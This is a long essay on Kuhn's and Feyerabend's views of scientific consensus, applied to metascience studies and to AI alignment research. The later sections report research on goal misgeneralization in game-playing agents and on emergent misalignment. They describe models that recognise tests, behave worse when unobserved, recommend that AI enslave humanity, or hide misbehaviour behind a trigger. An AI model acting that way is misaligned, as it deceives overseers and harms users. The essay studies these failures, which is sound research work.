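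They took the papers each of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used software that compares the content of papers to find the ones most similar to each paper. They treated each resulting collection as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields with an average of 76 papers each when the scientist died. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the deaths, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably caused by the deaths.

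After a star's death, former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. People who had never worked with the star published about 9 per cent more, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Among the non-collaborators' papers, the number in the most cited 1 per cent of their year rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the non-collaborators had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main topics, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its earlier work.

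Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders directly. Only three of the 452 had sat on a government grant panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by outsiders rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with an above-average citation record, and by a statistically negligible 4 per cent after the death of a less-cited one. Outsiders also produced less new work where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, although that estimate is imprecise. This is good evidence of a problem with Chang's tolerant pluralism, because a dominant group can discourage rivals without suppressing anyone.

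The study by Azoulay and colleagues does not show that the newcomers were right. As far as they could tell from citations, the newcomers' papers did not overturn the subfield's earlier findings. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other fields, and nobody knows what those fields lost. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They reached a better conclusion in the published article, where they called the effect on society ambiguous and allowed that gatekeeping might help a young field build on shared assumptions.

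Kuhn could accept all of these numbers. Molecular biology had a settled framework throughout the period, and Azoulay and colleagues describe their subject as normal science. They studied the influence of leading scientists within a paradigm, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when a whole field shares one.

### Which problems scientists choose

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) applies Kuhn's phrase "the essential tension" to how often scientists choose safe problems over novel ones. The study used about 6.5 million abstracts from a medical database whose indexers list the chemicals each article deals with. It counted two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same article. A link could repeat a known pair, join two known chemicals for the first time, or bring in a chemical that nobody had studied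 before.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of the links between chemicals repeated a known pair, 12.4 per cent joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the ratio of untried to known pairs rose from 22 to 1 to 188 to 1. Most untried pairs are surely not worth trying, but it would be a strange coincidence if the number of worthwhile ones had grown only in proportion to the known pairs.

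In biomedical chemistry, articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had also made novel choices more often than other authors. But a project testing a new link can expect more citations than a safe one only if it is more than 76 per cent as likely to produce a publication (8.38 divided by 11.00). For a new chemical, the threshold is 65 per cent. Foster and colleagues thought that novel projects probably fall short of these thresholds, and that scientists who take them on accept the risk for a chance at fame. If so, the rewards in this field are too small to spread researchers across approaches as they do in Kitcher's model. But the failure rate is a guess, because failed projects left no article to count.

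The larger difficulty is that a new pair of chemicals is not a rival theory. A chemist who makes a new compound and finds that it behaves as expected has taken the riskiest option in this scheme without challenging any theory. A chemist who weighed another roasted metal in 1770 would have been repeating a known pair, but such weighings helped to overturn the phlogiston theory. The results show that chemists mostly return to familiar materials, but not whether they ignored alternatives to their theories.

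Researchers may also converge because they share a tool. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods and found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Many of these used older pattern-finding techniques, so the findings apply mostly to those techniques and only tentatively to today's chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project more than a year earlier.

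To measure how wide a range of subjects the papers covered, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 others from the same discipline, and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. Over 1,000 such draws, the typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. The AI papers seemed to be more concentrated mainly because scientists used AI most on problems where data were plentiful.

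The abstract describes the first result as a shrinking of the volume of topics that scientists study, which is too strong. The study compares papers that use AI with papers that do not, so it does not show that science as a whole has become narrower, and fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI. Papers that share any method will probably lie somewhat closer together, because they share some vocabulary. A comparison with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the 4.63 per cent is due to AI. The measure also depends on a single outlying paper in each draw, though a second measure, based on how evenly the papers were spread, gave a result in the same direction. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of AI from the qualities of the scientists who adopt it.

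If the effect is real, it matters to the dispute because neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend paid much attention to this kind of convergence. These scientists choose similar problems because the tool works best on those problems, and they need not agree about any theory. The field could therefore lose some of its variety without gaining the shared expectations that Kuhn valued.

### When a field publishes too much to read

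A field can also concentrate on established work because its members can't keep up with new papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, proposed that when thousands of papers come out every year, overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know. They also proposed that with so many new ideas competing, none gets enough sustained attention to spread. They tested these ideas on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

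In electrical engineering, one of Chu and Evans's examples, the most cited 1 per cent of papers collected 8.6 per cent of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The share of the least cited half fell from 43.7 per cent to a little over 20. Across all subjects, the list of the fifty most cited papers also became more stable as fields grew. Chu and Evans measured this with the correlation between one year's ranking and the next, which is 1 if the order stays the same. They estimated it at 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000.

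Leading papers may hold their ranks longer in large fields partly because the citation gaps between them are wider. In a small field, these papers are often only a few citations apart, so chance reorders them every year. Age also matters, because small new fields may try various ideas, settle on a fruitful one and grow as a result, which would make a stable list a sign of success. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, admitted that they could not rule this out directly, though they doubted that any early set of papers could be the best guide for many decades. When they compared each subject with itself over time and allowed for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation in rankings by only 0.09. A hundredfold increase would then raise it by about 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the simpler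 estimate, so size still seems to have an effect, but a much smaller one.

They also found that the same engineers changed their citation habits as the field grew. When the field was ten times as large, a citation by a given author was about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the most cited 0.1 per cent of papers. This is their best evidence for overload, because differences in newcomers' training cannot explain it.

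The other main result concerns a score for how disruptive a paper is. Let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. The score is

(a − b)/(a + b + c)

A paper's disruption score is positive when most of the papers that cite it do not also cite the earlier work it builds on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. Chu and Evans estimated that 49 per cent of papers have a positive score in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only 13 per cent do in a field that publishes 100,000.

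Researchers have argued about this disruption score since 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used it to claim that papers and patents had become less disruptive over the decades. Vincent Holst and his colleagues replied that the decline came from gaps in the databases. If a database is missing a paper's references, it can't count later papers that cite them, so the paper gets the highest possible score. Such gaps are more common in older records. Park and his co-authors answered that the decline remains when they allow for those papers. According to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Alexander Petersen and his colleagues objected that as scientists publish more, there is more to cite, so average scores should fall even if nothing else changes. Their own analysis suggested that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

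Neither objection was aimed at the comparison between small and large fields, but Petersen's probably applies to it, since authors in larger fields have more to cite. The disruption results are therefore the weakest part of Chu and Evans's case. The objections do not affect the results about the stable lists.

A stable list of most-cited papers does not show that a theory dominates. By most counts, the most cited paper in science is Oliver Lowry's 1951 description of a way to measure protein in a solution, which scientists with rival theories can all cite. The subjects that Chu and Evans compared are also far larger than the communities of about a hundred people that Kuhn had in mind by 1969. Chu and Evans thought that progress might happen in smaller groups but said they lacked a precise way to identify them at scale. In Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science*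 (2021), Graff Zivin, one of the economists who studied the deaths of star scientists, said it is unclear how to define a field or novelty. The subfields in his own study are much closer in size to Kuhn's communities.

### What would test Kuhn's claim

Kuhn claimed that scientists who share a paradigm discover its errors sooner. These four studies counted papers, topics and citations, but did not measure how quickly a field discovers an error. When a field keeps citing the same papers, the counts cannot show whether it is stuck or doing the detailed work in which Kuhn expected anomalies to appear.

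*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) offers slightly more direct evidence. It uses the subfields from the study of star scientists and reports that an area whose work has not spread widely is more likely to collapse later. This could mean that a closed group had protected weak results from outside criticism, which would count against Kuhn. But a collapse in attention doesn't show that the work was wrong, since scientists also leave areas that have gone out of fashion or whose problems they have solved.

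Having rival theories is not enough either. *How failure to falsify in high-volume science contributes to the replication crisis* (Rajtmajer, Errington and Hillary, 2022) describes research on traumatic brain injury, where two prominent hypotheses contradict each other and researchers have done little to test them directly. Feyerabend expected comparing rivals to expose their faults, but here hardly anyone was comparing them. Counting the theories in a field does not show whether researchers are testing them against each other.

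A proper test would have to start from a list of claims that fields once accepted and that later evidence showed to be false. For each claim, researchers would record when the available instruments could first have revealed the error, when somebody reported a discrepancy, and when the field gave the claim up. These dates can be far apart, as they were for Mercury's orbit and the ulcer bacterium. Kuhn's claim is mainly about how soon a field notices a discrepancy, and a field could notice one quickly but take decades to understand it.

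The list of errors would have to rely on some later and more powerful method, because a field that is bad at finding its own errors would otherwise seem to have made few. Large genetic studies, for example, have shown that many reported links between single genes and depression were false, so a historian could now check which research groups had doubted them early.

The researchers would also have to measure agreement by reading papers for their assumptions, because citing the same method is weak evidence of shared beliefs. They would need cases where the level of agreement changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the theory. Otherwise, fields with good theories would tend to have both more agreement and fewer errors, and nobody could tell whether agreement had reduced errors.

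The deaths of star scientists provide some cases of this kind. Azoulay and colleagues have already matched subfields that lost a star with subfields whose star was still alive, so researchers could compare how quickly errors were found in similar papers published before the death. If Kuhn is right, scientists should find errors more slowly after losing a leader who held their subfield together. Feyerabend would expect newcomers to find more errors, especially in assumptions that everyone in the subfield had shared.

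## Whether alignment research has a paradigm, and what each side would advise

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The label matters to the choice between one framework and several because Kuhn recommended concentrated work only for fields that already have a consistently successful theory.

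The field began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that people would lose control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this fear into five technical problems, such as systems that find loopholes in the reward they are trained on. Many researchers now work on training models with human feedback, and others on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, and red-teamers try to provoke it into bad behaviour. AI control researchers look for ways to stop a badly aligned model from doing harm. A smaller group works on agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of systems that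 pursue goals.

### Kuhn's marks, one subfield at a time

In the pre-paradigm fields that Kuhn described, rival schools keep arguing about foundations. They share no model solutions to copy and do not agree on which problems are urgent.

Alignment as a whole fits this description quite well. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi pointed out that readers of the Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers publish, usually classify a new post by its author and a few keywords. He contrasted this with complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are, where most papers report one of a few types of result and any trained reader knows how to judge them. Alignment researchers also keep returning to foundational questions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the work on agent foundations began, reviewed a range of research proposals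 and argued that the field was neglecting a "hard bit" of the problem. He expects that when a system becomes generally capable, its good behaviour will not carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do, and that many existing safeguards will then fail.

Researchers disagree about whether solving the five problems of 2016 for today's systems would help with much more capable ones, so the list is less agreed than it looks. The forum post *PSA* claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, but concedes that it is often debatable which work counts. Researchers in a mature field would not usually disagree about which of them were working on its central problem.

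Kuhn later said he should have started from communities of about a hundred specialists, and alignment research looks different when we take its subfields separately. Training on human feedback has something like a model solution. Developers ask people to compare pairs of a model's answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that around 2018 Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a different proposal for supervising very capable systems, but all did experimental work on human feedback. They resembled the followers of Franklin and Symmer, who disagreed about electrical fluids but carried on with the same research.

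Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with this technique to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The technique is a paradigm in Masterman's sense, a concrete piece of work that others can use to solve further puzzles. But the puzzle it solves is how to make a model give answers that people like. Ngo argues that very little distinguishes this work from what someone interested only in making systems more capable would have done. Researchers who agree on how to do the work still disagree about whether it is alignment research.

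It is harder to say whether interpretability has a paradigm. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the subfield has had one from the start, because it took over the concepts, methods and standards of computational neuroscience. Interpretability researchers assume that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. They switch off parts of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists disable parts of a brain.

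Sharkey's history follows Kuhn's cycle. From about 2012 researchers showed that some artificial neurons had recognisable roles, but in 2016 they reported neurons that respond to several unrelated things. They made little progress on this anomaly until 2022, when a detailed study of small models showed how a network can represent more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Researchers then adopted sparse dictionary learning, a method for separating the overlapping features. By 2025 this method had its own anomalies. Nobody could say exactly what a feature was, single features split into several when researchers used a larger dictionary, and attempts to use the features for practical tasks had mixed results. Sharkey thinks the subfield is in crisis again. He proposes a successor that breaks down a network's parameters instead of its activity, but admits that it does not yet work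 reliably or on a large scale.

Neuroscientists had known about neurons with mixed roles since perhaps 1998, and the dictionary method came from their field in the 1990s. Interpretability researchers found their anomaly by ordinary work within their own framework, as Kuhn would expect, but the explanation and the remedy had been available in neuroscience for years. This case supports Chang's interactive pluralism better than it supports Kuhn or Feyerabend.

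Other people deny that interpretability has a real paradigm. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* compares it to the random fact-gathering that Kuhn described in early sciences. One of its examples is a device whose reading rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. The device is evidently measuring entropy, but a researcher without that concept would conclude that it responds to two unrelated things. Researchers also disagree about standards. Some want to understand the machine, while others judge a method by whether it improves some measure of safety more than methods that take less effort and ignore the model's insides. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the second standard drives out the first, because only work that beats those easier methods survives.

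These critics and Sharkey differ less than they seem to, since a field can share a framework that isn't any good. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* also describes the inherited paradigm as unfortunate, because neuroscience has made slow progress with it.

Agent foundations has mathematical results that other researchers can check. One well-known paper defines a standard for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and proves that an algorithm can meet it. But agent foundations makes few predictions about the systems companies are building, and at least one early contributor doubts that it has much to do with them.

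Kuhn's four conditions for a mature science are a better test of alignment research than the label "paradigm". Human-feedback training succeeds fairly consistently at ordinary requests, but no theory explains why it works and where it will stop working. Interpretability has several theories but too few consistent successes. Agent foundations doesn't meet the first condition, which is to make concrete predictions about some range of phenomena. By this standard none of the three is mature, although two of them have shared methods and plenty of puzzles.

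### Arguments about the label

Shimi agreed that alignment lacks a paradigm but thought forcing one on the field would be a mistake. He considered two ways of doing so. The field could study a basic concept, such as agency, until it was fully understood and alignment became easy. But the first paradigm of a science has rarely suited the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and replacing it takes decades or even centuries, which researchers may not have. Alternatively, the field could fix its assumptions about what AI systems will be like and what counts as good behaviour, and work only on the resulting problem. Researchers would then make progress without knowing whether they were working towards the right thing.

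Shimi proposed instead that researchers sort their work by what it contributes. Some of it describes the AI systems that people will build, some describes what we want from them, and the rest assumes answers to both questions and looks for a way to make the systems do what we want. Each part could contain several paradigms. Some readers replied that hardly anybody was asking for a single paradigm (Shimi had heard the demand only in private conversations), and that fitting several paradigms into a common structure itself makes a field more paradigmatic. Shimi largely accepted the second point. The most useful part of his proposal is that researchers would have to state which systems and which kind of good behaviour they are assuming, since Feyerabend thought a field would miss its unstated assumptions.

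Another critic thinks the label "pre-paradigmatic" reflects the community that uses it more than the problem itself. He is an alignment researcher outside effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the field. He says he sees the claim almost only on the forums of that movement and the closely related rationalist community. In his experience, posts about having no framework do well there, while posts that choose one and use it to design something get little attention. Some funders also say they want to support pre-paradigmatic research, which gives researchers a reason never to leave that stage.

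Where people use the word "paradigm" is weak evidence of whether their field has one, since researchers who are busy with puzzles seldom discuss the question. The argument about incentives is stronger. The social scientists Kuhn described wanted their fields to look mature before they were, but people who are paid to look for foundations may be tempted to keep calling their field immature after it has matured.

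Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks many people have misread Kuhn. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, had advised newcomers to spend a lot of effort explaining their concepts and plans, so that a paradigm could eventually emerge. Kwa replied that a paradigm wins by solving a few problems that rival groups also regard as acute, not by people explaining themselves until they agree. He therefore advised researchers to ask other groups which problems matter, and then use their own methods to solve some of them.

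Kwa's reading of Kuhn is right. Franklin's theory won over most electricians because it explained the Leyden jar, which everybody wanted to understand. Kwa's advice should work within interpretability, where people agreed that neurons with mixed roles were a problem. It is harder to follow across alignment research as a whole, because even successful experiments on current models won't impress somebody who thinks such experiments reveal almost nothing about much more capable models.

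A member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong used to think that alignment should become paradigmatic, but now wants it to be a field that can form a paradigm, go through a crisis and form another. For this, researchers need good ways of agreeing on what counts as progress, such as better reviewing. A colleague he was talking to worried that people would chase any official ranking, which would move their judgement further from reality. A commenter on their exchange proposed taking results from some years ago that people now consider progress, and checking how highly researchers rated them at the time. This check relies on hindsight, as Lakatos's verdicts do, and would at least show how far to trust the field's present enthusiasm.

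### Whether more researchers help

Soares argued that the lack of shared foundations matters in practice because alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. People with real vision who join the field usually start in a new direction instead of building on someone else's work. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes, for example, do not help each other.

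Some people answered that several groups in interpretability and scalable oversight do build on shared work. Others said that separate attempts are also useful. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, the value of the best of n independent attempts grows roughly as n^(1/α), where a smaller α means the best ideas stand out more. With α = 2, four times as many researchers would produce a best idea about twice as good, and with α close to 1, almost four times as good. This is a fair reply about finding ideas, but each idea may still need years of work that can't be done in parallel. Kitcher's model leaves this out because it assumes that more people can always make up for less time.

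In December 2024 Wentworth published a much gloomier diagnosis in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He had hoped the field would become paradigmatic and then progress much faster, but he wrote that this hope was "basically dead". He thinks a paradigm has formed to some extent, but around easy problems instead of the ones that decide whether people survive. He compares researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

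Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, one of whom works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check its answers. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. The other works on training models by having them debate, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Nobody can easily measure how much either project helps humanity survive, so the field fills up with people who chose easier problems. Wentworth adds that many newcomers also turn away from a hard problem within seconds of meeting it and justify the choice afterwards. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability of postdoctoral physicists and let them form a mostly separate community.

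Kuhn would not have been surprised by this outcome. In *Structure* he wrote that scientists with a paradigm choose problems they expect to be able to solve, and that the most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. A paradigm can keep a community away from such problems. Wentworth hoped a paradigm would direct people to the hardest problems, but Kuhn thought it did nearly the opposite.

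Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, replied with an analogy to neural networks, which many linguists and computer scientists dismissed for years as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress on real intelligence. The networks were shallow in many ways, but scaling them up still turned out to be progress. Gao also thought that most work in every field is bad and that this does not prevent fast progress. Wentworth accepted that, but said that in alignment the bad work was also the most influential. He agreed that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

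A later reviewer of the post thought much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems that researchers can make progress on. The reviewer also thought Wentworth had misjudged some newcomers' technical background. Another reviewer found his account of how people flinch from hard problems insightful, but thought good work can also come from curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem.

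Gao's analogy shows that Wentworth could be wrong, but it gives no reason to expect that he is. The critics of neural networks eventually saw the networks do things they had said were out of reach. Nobody can yet run Wentworth's test, which is whether today's methods will still work on systems much more intelligent than people. Another participant complained that people with Wentworth's worries repeat the same general objection without taking up the details of the research they reject, though researchers are often willing to change direction when somebody does. A separate community of physicists would make this problem worse, and on Feyerabend's account a rival helps only when somebody compares it with the view it opposes.

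Wentworth also describes how the head of an AI company who wants to be first may prefer whichever account of the risks is compatible with racing ahead, and how that account may become the company's official view. This is close to the field Gillies imagined, in which one theory wins because its followers control the jobs. Ngo tells a similar story about OpenAI, where people took the success of Christiano's forecasts of how AI would develop as support for the company's research and overall strategy, though the forecasts did not show that either was sound.

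### Whether anyone checks the results

Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers early data on how alignment researchers handle evidence. He registered a plan to draw at least thirty papers at random from four areas and have two people code each one. In July 2026 he reported a pilot with ten papers, which he coded alone. Four were about human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

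None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers that do is 0 to 27.8 per cent. The four papers on red-teaming and robustness were the only ones to report worst-case or adversarial tests. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, but only one met the standard for openness about data and methods.

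Navaie warns that the sample is small, that nobody has checked his coding, and that his markers are only conservative signs of what researchers do. Another problem is that a new paper will seldom cite a replication of its own claim, even in a field that replicates a lot, because usually nobody has had time to do one. Counting later papers that repeat each result would be a better measure. Navaie also has no matching sample from another part of machine learning, so we can't tell whether alignment is worse than neighbouring fields.

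The result is only a rough indication, but it matters to Kuhn's case because his mechanism assumes that specialists repeat and extend each other's work in enough detail to notice errors. Without that, a field could share a framework and still miss its errors. The subfields also differ, so worst-case testing seems to be a habit of some subfields rather than a standard that all alignment researchers share.

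### What Kuhn, Feyerabend and Lakatos would advise

Kuhn would probably have recommended constant criticism to alignment researchers, as he did to other immature fields. Agent foundations could carry on much as it is. In areas with working methods, he would have wanted detailed measurement, such as how a model's behaviour differs between tests and use, and how that difference changes as models grow. The aim would be to form expectations precise enough for a small departure to stand out. Alignment has few such expectations. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, such as how well they follow their written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Unlike Newton's theory, this trend gives no reason to treat any particular departure from it as important.

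Feyerabend would have questioned the word "aligned" in that result. A model may score well because it has acquired the goals its developers wanted, or because it has learned what testers reward and can recognise a test. Navaie makes a related point, that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. A good score fits both explanations, just as a stone landing at the foot of the tower fits both a moving and a resting Earth. Someone who records the score as "alignment" has already chosen between them. Even if the scores were excellent, Feyerabend would advise developing the unwelcome explanation until it predicts something the other does not, for example that the model will behave worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

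Gao recommends something similar in research on model organisms, in which people deliberately produce a suspected failure in a model, with as little artificial help as possible, and study how it arises. Wentworth considers this work basically useless for aligning systems smarter than people, at least in the form it has taken so far. But it is one of the few ways to turn an abstract worry into a claim researchers can test this year.

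Lakatos would have asked each programme to keep a public record of what it predicted and what happened. He would have credited the programme that Christiano called prosaic alignment, which assumes that people will build general AI by scaling up known methods, without new insights into intelligence. Ngo, a severe critic of what that programme became, thinks this assumption has held up and that Christiano's forecast of gradual progress was more accurate than Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden jump. But these successes concern how AI develops, so the programme would need a separate record of whether its methods keep AI safe.

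Ngo also describes a line of argument that Lakatos would have called degenerating. Some researchers defended speeding up AI by arguing that it would use up the easy gains and make a sudden jump less likely later. Whichever input they wanted to speed up, they assumed that another would stay scarce enough to limit the pace. The strongest candidate was computer chips, but Ngo thinks events have undermined it. No event could refute the argument, because one can still imagine a worse world in which nobody had sped anything up. Soares's claim that good behaviour will fail to carry over would also do badly by this standard. It does not specify how capable a system must be before this happens, so no success with current models can count against it.

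### What the advice depends on

All of this advice assumes that tests eventually reveal failures, which is partly in doubt in alignment. Navaie points out that a general AI system has effectively unlimited possible inputs, so no finite set of tests can rule out a rare disaster, and that a capable model might hide its faults during evaluation. This is the biggest problem for Kuhn's method, because a field that uses one set of tests for years would miss any fault those tests cannot detect, as the chemists who used the standard test for the goodness of air failed to recognise oxygen. Researchers with rival approaches can help by suggesting different tests, if a suitable test exists.

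The historical cases also took a long time, more than half a century for Mercury's orbit. Sharkey describes interpretability going from its first troublesome neurons in 2016 to a second crisis in 2025, which suggests cycles can be much shorter where experiments are easy to run. Lack of time is therefore a weaker objection to Kuhn than Shimi feared, at least for questions people can study in existing models. The same objection applies to Feyerabend, because rival theories take time to build, as the kinetic theory did.

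The condition that alignment is most likely to lack is that people can survive their errors. Astronomers' failure to understand Mercury's orbit hurt nobody. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about much, but both think that people may have to align a sufficiently powerful system on the first attempt. Navaie writes that researchers cannot ethically "test to failure" when the failure might be civilisation-wide. None of the three philosophers designed a method for that situation, since each relied in some way on people surviving a theory's failure, learning from it and replacing the theory.

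How bad this is depends on whether failures in weaker systems are a reliable guide to failures in stronger ones. If AI improves gradually and the same faults appear early in milder forms, the patient work Kuhn recommends would find many of them before it is too late. If Soares is right, the evidence from weaker systems will be most misleading when it matters most. Feyerabend's approach would then have an advantage, because a rival theory can show that a familiar, seemingly harmless observation is evidence against the accepted view, as the kinetic theory did with Brownian motion.

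Rivals offer that advantage only if they predict something, and few alignment theories do. Some of the most radical ones are about systems that do not exist yet, and do not specify what we should observe in current systems. Funding more people to hold such views would not achieve much by itself. It would be more useful to fund some of them to work out what their theories predict about existing models, and to ask those who disagree to say beforehand which result would change their minds.

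## How flaws in alignment methods have come to light

Researchers have found several flaws in alignment methods since 2019, and the published record often shows how. In each of the four cases compared here, they could have found the flaw through work within an approach, as Kuhn would expect, through a rival view, as Feyerabend would expect, or by luck.

### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

Developers often train an AI agent by rewarding it for doing what they want, then judge it by how much reward it earns. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that a high reward does not show what the agent has learned to pursue. They imagined an agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for anything red will earn the same reward.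 The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects, where the second agent would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

Their main concern was that a trained network might itself search through possible plans for those that best meet some goal of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and admitted that the conditions that produce one are very poorly understood. Their paper was an argument and contained no experiments.

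In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

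The same thing happened in other games. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Other agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and trained where chests outnumbered keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also compared two networks that had trained together, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimating network gave its highest values to positions against the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the acting network moved through it in all 114 cases, so a single training run had produced two different wrong goals.

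The remedy was simple once people knew the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents find them everywhere. The failure is still easy to miss. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent reached the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent, so without the baseline its score could be mistaken for partial success.

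The CoinRun experiment is a good case for Feyerabend. Researchers had designed CoinRun and its companion games to test whether agents could cope with unfamiliar levels, but the standard version of CoinRun always put the coin at the right. The scores therefore fitted two accounts, that the agents had learned to reach the coin or that they had learned to move right, and more training on the same levels could not have separated them. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they already took the second, unorthodox account seriously. People had discussed the worry informally since at least 2016, and two of the experiments came from suggestions on the Alignment Forum, one of them by Hubinger.

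Kuhn could answer that everything else about the work was ordinary. The researchers took standard games and a standard training method and made a small change. Specialists in image recognition already knew that their systems could rely on misleading shortcuts, so somebody would probably soon have tried the same with game-playing agents. The theory also predicted much less than the kinetic theory did for Brownian motion, since it did not specify which wrong goal an agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues wrote that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The rival view helped researchers decide where to look, but they have confirmed only its less ambitious part.

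### Insecure code and hostile answers

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups these agents with a later surprise as two cases of models generalising in ways nobody intended. Jan Betley and his colleagues were studying fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security holes and did not warn the user of them. The discovery grew out of experiments on models' self-awareness, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

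In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recalls that he had been giving the insecure-code experiment low priority when he asked the fine-tuned model how aligned it was with human values. It rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. His colleague Anna Sztyber suggested asking for a napalm recipe, but the model refused. They then asked for its three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a plainly hostile answer.

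The paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia (2026), in a Japanese summary, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The team called this emergent misalignment.

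Two controls narrowed down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request made clear that it was for teaching, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. In another version, described in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the model learned to write insecure code only when the user's text contained a trigger. It then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

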